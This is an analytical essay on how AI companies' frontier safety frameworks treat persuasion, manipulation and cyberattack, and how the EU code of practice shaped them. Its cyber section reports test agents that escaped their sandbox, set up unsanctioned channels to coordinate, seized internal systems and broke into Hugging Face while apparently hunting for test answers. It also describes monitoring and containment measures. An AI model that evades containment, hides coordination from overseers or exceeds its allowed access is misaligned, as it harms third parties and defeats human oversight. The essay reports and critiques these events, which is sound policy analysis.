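Persuasion may also have failed to meet OpenAI's severity criterion. A rigged debate or a stolen election would be very serious, but it would not obviously cause deaths or economic damage on the required scale. It could conceivably do so by leading to civil violence, but that path would have many more uncertain steps than the path from a pathogen to an outbreak.

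Other critics worried more about the direction of the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems came close to posing them.

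OpenAI's published ratings neither confirm nor rule out Bogen's suspicion. They had stayed at medium for eight months, so OpenAI didn't remove the category after finding that the risk had fallen. They also don't show that a model was about to reach high. Even if one had been, the new framework allows OpenAI to release a model rated high with adequate safeguards, so it had less need to drop the category to keep releasing models.

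An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and much less clear-cut than a weapons attack or a hack. Persuasion also has good uses. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Most users lose little when a company refuses to help with a pathogen, but a model that couldn't make a convincing argument would be a worse tutor and editor.

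The appeal to society-wide solutions is less convincing. OpenAI's examples were its role in C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records can help people recognise a fake photograph, but they do little about a persuasive chatbot, because its users usually know they are talking to an AI.

### The largest experiments on political persuasion

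Three months after the removal, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provided much better evidence than either side had used. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model instructed to win them over to one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

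The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on average, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what makes a model persuasive:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points.
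- **Selecting replies.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose every reply. This raised a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, at least level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.
- **Personal information.** Telling the model about the participant, or training it on such information, added less than half a point.
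- **Facts.** Models with instructions to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The most persuasive models gave people a large number of claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. These results count against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring messages to their individual weaknesses. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also lowered the share of their claims that were true.

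The result for the small Llama model creates problems for every side of the dispute over OpenAI's list. A threshold for a company's most capable models would miss a small model that someone has downloaded and tuned to persuade. This supports OpenAI's view that no company can solve the problem alone, but it also weakens the company's case for relying on monitoring, because nobody monitors a model that runs on a propagandist's own computer.

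### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, Google added an entry for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

Under this wording, a model must affect what people do as well as what they believe, and it must do so while interacting with them. The threshold therefore doesn't clearly cover a model that writes thousands of posts for a propagandist to publish elsewhere. Google classes the risk as misuse, which leaves out a chatbot that flatters its users without being told to. Google also gives no figure for a "substantial" change or a "severe" harm.

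*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the entry as an application of Google's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that Google had also developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google therefore had a way to measure the risk when it added the entry, but it had also had persuasion tests in 2024 and did not list the risk then.

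Google agrees with OpenAI on some of the facts. It says that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI leaves a harm off its main list if it is slow and can be remedied. Google uses the same point only to argue against very costly security for the model's weights. The two companies could therefore have made opposite decisions without disagreeing about how manipulation works.

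Google called its manipulation threshold exploratory and said it might change substantially. In April 2026, Google kept both the threshold's wording and the "exploratory" label. The new lower tier for weapons has no counterpart for manipulation, though manipulation seems at least as likely as weapons to cause less-than-severe harm.

### Testing for manipulation with people

Google published its first results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). The study had 610 participants in the UK. Some discussed an issue with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments for one side. Google then measured whether participants had changed their views and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

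Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the cards on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not have significantly more effect. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of even the alert threshold. The company doesn't say where that threshold lies, so a reader can't tell how far short the model fell.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much larger set of nine studies, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one of the funds.

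Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on evidence the person can examine. To separate the two, they had one group of participants talk to a chatbot that was told to use specific manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. For a second group, they gave the chatbot the hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or make up information. A third group read one-sided cards instead of using a chatbot.

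The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the position the chatbot or the cards favoured. The percentages come from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

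In policy and finance, both chatbots clearly did better than the cards, but the difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance. The instructions to manipulate led significantly more people to switch only in health. In the policy studies, the researchers found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other, but the extra manipulation made little difference to how many people changed their minds.

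Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to adopt the chatbot's view in conversations where it made such appeals, and more likely to when it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear or guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

Manipulation is also hard to recognise. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI model to find it in the transcripts. On a small sample, experts agreed with the AI only slightly more than chance would predict, and they agreed with lay people no more than chance would predict. This makes the counts uncertain and shows that researchers are far from a shared standard for identifying manipulation.

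The chatbot affected people's behaviour less than their beliefs. In the finance studies, 62% of participants who talked to a chatbot told to manipulate them staked some of a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. When the chatbot argued for one side of a policy question, about 40% were willing to sign a petition for that side, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. The researchers found no reliable effect on political donations or on whether people would pay for a trial of a food supplement.

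The results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country or subject may not generalize to another. That is a problem for a framework with a single threshold, because a company would have to run expensive studies in many places before it could confidently say that a model was below the threshold.

The studies have a more basic limitation as a test of Google's threshold, which is that they measure whether people changed their minds but not why. Someone who moved money into the safe fund may have been tricked or may have heard a good argument. The two chatbots did about equally well on policy and finance, so much of the effect there was probably ordinary persuasion.

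Google's tests also don't settle how readily its models help people who want to manipulate others. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models tried to argue for harmful positions when asked. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even on mass murder. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on topics that nearly everyone considers harmful, though they usually did for conspiracy theories. Gemini 3 Pro was thus the most willing of the three models, although Google is the only one of their developers with a threshold for manipulation. In Google's own report, outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain the disagreement.

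### From a changed opinion to a changed election

A shift of ten points on a 100-point scale doesn't mean 10% of voters change sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement, while someone who moves from 45 to 55 now leans towards agreeing. Even people who change their minds about a policy may still vote for the same party.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. This is a lot for a single short conversation. In OpenAI's earlier voice study, the effect had nearly disappeared within a week. The GPT-4o result doesn't show what happens over a longer period, or after many conversations, whose effects might build up or wear off. Akbulut and colleagues measured the effects in the same session, so their results don't show whether changes in belief last.

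The experiments also ensured that people would talk to the chatbot, because researchers paid them to take part and required at least a short exchange. A political campaign would have to get voters to start a conversation and stay in it, and its opponents could also use chatbots. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, Google DeepMind, 2026) likewise warns that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

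The study closest to a real election, by Hause Lin and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland, again mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. This makes an effect on elections more plausible, but such an experiment can't show that a chatbot changed an election's result.

A model might also have a modest effect on most people and a severe one on a few who are isolated or unwell, and an average would not show this. Radsch's objection was about these vulnerable people, and ethics rules make it very hard to study them. Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements and small sums of money because they couldn't justify causing real harm.

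There is strong evidence that chatbots can change people's opinions in one conversation, and fairly good evidence that some of the change lasts for weeks. There is little evidence on whether this could cause catastrophic harm. A company can reasonably leave persuasion off its list if it requires a clear path to catastrophe, or include it if it wants early warning.

### A return for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI is mainly concerned with coordinated campaigns, whereas Google is concerned with what a model can do to the person talking to it. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues explicitly excluded the use of AI to produce material for influence campaigns, so Google's tests would reveal little about the risk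 on OpenAI's list.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes more sense under this definition. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and coordination, which a company can look for only after people start using the model. But the entry is much weaker than the one OpenAI removed in 2025, under which a high rating could have blocked a release. The new entry sets no risk levels, and OpenAI is still working out how to assess this category, although it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three.

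The law drove this change. The European code of practice covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* still leaves it out. If new evidence were the main reason, OpenAI would presumably have added manipulation to its framework as well.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list in 2025 looks like a matter of definition, because OpenAI cited its criteria and no new finding about what models could do. But it published the criteria and the removal in the same document, so an outsider can't tell whether it wrote the criteria first and then found that persuasion didn't meet them, or already wanted to move persuasion elsewhere.

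Google's addition is the hardest to explain. The company credits its own research, and it had new tests ready. But the final European code had come out two months earlier with a category of the same name, and in the new version of its framework Google also promised to review whether the framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", the term used in the EU's AI law. Research probably shaped how Google defined and tested the category, and the law may have influenced the timing. Google can't have been responding to a model that was already dangerous, because the first model tested against the threshold, in results published two months after the addition, was well below the level of concern.

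## Cyberattack

Unlike persuasion, cyberattack was in all the early documents. OpenAI and Google have kept it, but Anthropic removed it in February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic decided not to release a new model to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking. OpenAI had thresholds for cyberattack and tested for it regularly. During one of those tests, in July 2026, its models broke into another company's systems.

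### A category that Anthropic never completed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, named cyberattacks alongside CBRN weapons as a form of catastrophic misuse, but cyber never got its own threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the policy that version 3.0 replaced listed cyber only as a capability under "active assessment", not as a formal category. Anthropic would keep studying how well its models could hack, but no result could trigger stronger safeguards the way a result in biology could.

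Version 3.0 removed all references to cyber operations without giving a reason. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic now thinks the risks it removed are unlikely to end in catastrophe. This is more plausible for cyberattacks than for nuclear weapons, because the policy sets a very high threshold for catastrophe, and even very costly cyberattacks have so far fallen well short of it. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with regulations uses the same lower threshold as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses), which a serious attack on hospitals or banks could exceed.

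In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warns that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all software could let someone acting alone cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. The harm would depend largely on how well societies recovered. People can rebuild hacked computers from backups, but a simultaneous attack on power, water and payments might do lasting damage before repairs were finished.

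### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day the new policy took effect. Because signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged the company's own systems. This was the first time Anthropic had done such a review. Anthropic says it discovered the jump in hacking ability during testing, so the timing doesn't show that it dropped cyber from the policy with this model in mind.

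The main finding was that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws and repair them. Anthropic concluded that a general release could also help attackers, and in April it offered the model only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, they may use the model only for cybersecurity work.

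Sharing a model this way gives defenders a head start. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper that makes a similar case, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. The advantage lasts only until attackers get comparable models, and it does little for an organisation that learns about a flaw but lacks the staff to fix it.

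In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back. In the assessment that the policy did require, Anthropic considered the four threats on its list and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it added that this would be true even after a general release. The cyber ability that led Anthropic to hold the model back was outside that assessment, although Anthropic tested it separately and had outside groups, including government organisations, test it too.

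Anthropic said it would use its findings to decide how to release later Claude models and what safeguards they needed. It was already developing the next models for general use, along with those safeguards, so it presented the restriction as a response to this model at this time. Its policy still doesn't set a level of hacking ability at which a later model must stay restricted, or a standard for deciding when the safeguards are good enough.

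### What OpenAI's entry required

OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity since its first framework in December 2023. The 2025 version has two thresholds:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks | Protect the model from theft; guard against misuse for external release; guard against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
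| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

The High entry also covers attacks by the model itself. OpenAI wrote that a model with this ability, if it could also work for long periods without direction, might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. Such a model could then "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI published this fifteen months before its models got out of a sandbox in July 2026, so the company had already considered this danger.

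Before any of its models had reached High, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rating.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was internally testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they got around the restrictions, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

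*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI (2026) published in August, attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Many copies of the models were working on separate tasks as agents, taking long series of actions on their own. They found ways to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not provided, and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some copies noticed that the activity was unauthorised and refused to join in, while others noticed and carried on.

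The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other online services without permission. They gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

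Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says that an alert on 19 July led its own staff to the agents' activity, and that they connected it with Hugging Face the next day. But state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI only worked out that its models were responsible after Hugging Face had found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. On either account, the agents had unauthorised internet access for more than a week before OpenAI responded. One of its teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was.

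OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else on the same scale. But California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

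### Why the listing didn't prevent it

The models were being tested for a listed capability, and OpenAI had left off its deployment safeguards to see the most the models could do. Testing for a dangerous capability can therefore be dangerous itself, and the risk grows as the models improve.

The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems while attempting the same kind of task. Adding the instructions and software used with a model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

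OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, which OpenAI had considered the riskiest work, but they didn't run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

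The framework's wording allowed this gap. At the High level, OpenAI has to guard against misuse when it releases a model to outsiders, but the research model was never going to be released. OpenAI also has to guard against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment", but a test isn't obviously a deployment. A company could read these rules carefully and still conclude that it was allowed to run a very capable hacking model with little supervision.

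Google's safeguards against misuse also begin only at release. Anthropic's entry for misaligned AI does apply inside the company, and its Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

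The cyber entries focused mainly on malicious customers, who cannot use a model until the company releases it. In July, the harm happened before any release and without a malicious user, so safeguards that began at release would have been too late.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August, less than three weeks after linking its models to the incident, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened security for Astra, paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

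On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in its post *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model it had placed at Critical. The evidence came from both automated tests and human experts:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- Because details of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
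- In work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

The result on the second test matters more than the perfect score on the first, because a model can't have memorised an attack on a flaw that wasn't public when it was trained. The expert work comes closest to the definition of Critical, which requires working attacks on real systems.

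Anthropic had described Mythos Preview in much the same terms in April. The model might have been close to OpenAI's Critical threshold, though reaching that threshold also requires success on many critical systems and with flaws of every severity. Anthropic's policy did not require the company to decide whether the model had reached such a threshold.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day it said it couldn't rule out Critical, and it continued the Astra work that met those controls. If the controls count as the specification, the rule required almost no halt. But OpenAI also paused its larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security, and restarted the largest only on 28 August. This suggests the standard was still unfinished while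 other work on Astra continued. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a model that is only possibly Critical.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, but it describes the pause mainly as a response to the Hugging Face incident. The incident and the rating came so close together that outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have done because of the rating alone.

### A release with limits

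OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, its highest level, and also decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for the release it was planning. Twenty-five days earlier, it had only been unable to rule out that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI reported that in a misuse test using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can try many times, so Astra's 8.5% failure rate would still be far too high if refusals were the only protection. OpenAI also uses separate filters, monitors accounts for abuse and applies stricter rules to users it considers risky.

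To check whether Astra might attack systems on its own initiative, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July test and planted tempting targets in the simulated systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but evidence about a propensity has the weaknesses described earlier, and OpenAI designed this test around an incident it had already studied closely.

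OpenAI also relies on monitors that check the released model for unauthorised actions and can stop a task partway through. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work.

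In practice, both companies gave selected defenders first access to the strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, while OpenAI planned a general release with those abilities restricted.

In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and a related story on the same page. When OpenAI wrote the rule, a Critical rating meant halting development.

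### OpenAI rewrites its approach

On 18 August OpenAI said it would change the *Preparedness Framework* to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Some rules changed immediately. The company now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

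In late September, OpenAI went further and argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that a goal to build towards, because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest description of the new approach. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

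During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. Monitors watch everything the most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can also halt a model through a central system, which stops its output within 35 seconds. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can catch it if it doesn't. Before public release, the company runs more tests, reviews the alerts from internal use and has outsiders test its most capable models.

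These rules close much of the gap that the July incident exposed, because protections now apply before a model is released. They also depend less on the list, since they cover a research model if it is among the company's most capable, whether or not anyone has rated it High or Critical in a particular category. This helps when a model does something its testers didn't expect. It also means that some of OpenAI's most important protections are now separate from the thresholds it published for outsiders.

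There is some early evidence on how well they work. In September, monitors caught a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Containment had failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed without another company's help. OpenAI also says it has delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

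Much of the new system relies on AI to monitor other AI systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies depend mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Outsiders may soon be able to check OpenAI's version more closely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that OpenAI would let METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring on site.

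### Whether the list made a difference

One way to read these events is that a company's judgement and its willingness to lose time matter more than the categories in its policy. Anthropic withheld a whole model even though its list had no entry for cyberattack. OpenAI had detailed thresholds, but they didn't prevent the break-in, and its strictest rule didn't stop all work on Astra. Several of OpenAI's most disruptive measures, including the pause in September, followed incidents.

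This account of what happened in 2026 is largely right, but it rests heavily on one good decision by Anthropic. Critics could have called a general release reckless, but it wouldn't have broken the company's policy. The same will be true of Anthropic's next model with strong hacking skills unless the company adds a threshold.

In February 2026, after OpenAI released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused it of leaving out the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. California's law on frontier AI prohibits companies from making misleading statements about their compliance, so the accusation could have had legal consequences. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

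OpenAI's rule is ambiguous about when safeguards against misalignment become compulsory. The cyber entry mentions the danger of a model escaping its restraints only in combination with long-range autonomy, one of OpenAI's research categories. The next column requires these safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning autonomy. A reader can therefore reasonably disagree with OpenAI's interpretation. If the rule hadn't been written down, though, nobody could have argued about whether OpenAI had broken it, and the company might never have had to explain what it meant.

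In the California lawsuit, the Attorney General also uses OpenAI's own statements against it, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. The Attorney General calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". The 2025 framework supports at least that last claim, since OpenAI had described how a capable model might bypass its sandboxes. But the state sued under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which can apply even to a company that has no list of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's public statements about its restrictions on Mythos Preview might create similar obligations.

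A written threshold is also little help to outsiders who can't see the evidence. OpenAI decides for itself when a model is Critical and when the safeguards are sufficient. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI seems to accept that its own rules aren't enough. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked for California's law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, which would also impose the cost on its competitors.

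The second reading is therefore too strong in claiming that outsiders have nothing to hold a company to when it acts outside a list, but it identifies the main thing Anthropic's approach lacks. Anthropic made the more cautious decision about release, but outsiders could check only OpenAI's against a published standard. Neither case shows how a company would behave if its list required it to abandon a release it badly wanted. Astra came closest, but OpenAI decided within a month that it could go ahead.

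## Lists written into law

In 2023 a company could drop an entry from its list of dangerous capabilities without breaking any law. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic or systemic risks from AI, and part of what these laws cover comes from the voluntary promises of 2023.

### From the White House to Brussels

In October 2023 the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. It reused most of the five areas from the White House commitments of that July, partly in the same words. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, repeats much of the list in recital 110, an explanatory passage that is not binding. The recital mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and discrimination, and disinformation.

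The binding part of the Act has no such list. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. A provider can show that it meets this requirement by following a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

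The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Those in charge of the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who, with 19 others, wrote the 2023 paper that named nine dangerous capabilities.

### Four versions of the European list

*EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025. The table shows which risks every signatory had to assess.

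| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required, as its own entry | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
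| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |

Automated AI research no longer has its own heading, but it is still covered by the final definition of loss of control, which includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". OpenAI's document for regulators therefore also puts self-improvement under loss of control, while its own *Preparedness Framework* keeps it separate.

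The most significant loss was discrimination, which the chairs moved in the third draft to a second list of risks that providers could consider if they wished. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the code was narrowing a law they had agreed on, and that considering risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. The Center for Democracy & Technology's European office made a similar complaint. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the code did too little to protect access to reliable information.

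Companies mostly objected to other parts of the code. In February 2025 Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, called it a step in the wrong direction and criticised its provisions on copyright and outside testing. Meta refused to sign the final text, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

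The chairs' explanation of the Act suggests why they demoted discrimination. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final text, they say that "systemic risk" is at its core specific to capabilities at or beyond the current frontier. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. Discrimination doesn't obviously depend on the most advanced models, since an old and simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate against many people. EU law also already prohibits much of it.

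But the same reasoning would count against including manipulation, which stayed on the required list in every draft. As described earlier, researchers made a small, freely available Llama model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The critics could point to recital 110, which names discrimination, and to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights. The chairs' reading of the law was defensible, but the law didn't require them to divide the risks as they did.

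Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that AI companies had better access to the chairs than anyone else. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions "provider workshops" in its introduction as a separate source of feedback. However, if the companies had been able to choose the entries, manipulation would probably have been removed, since OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list a month after this draft came out. Lobbying may have had more effect on what the code requires companies to do about a risk than on which risks it names.

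### Four named risks and a procedure

Under the final code, signatories must always assess the risks from CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what this could involve. METR, which grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4 for self-replication, wrote the document as a template for companies. Suppose a company is worried that its model could help a small group concentrate power. It would proceed roughly as follows:

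1. The company reviews possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. METR's August 2025 version gives concentration of power as an example, along with risks to freedom of expression, economic security and the welfare of animals.
2. It asks whether the risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities, could have a significant impact and could spread at scale. It can also consider how fast the harm would happen, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it would set off other harms.
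3. If it selects the risk, it defines risk tiers, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and says which safeguards each tier requires.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

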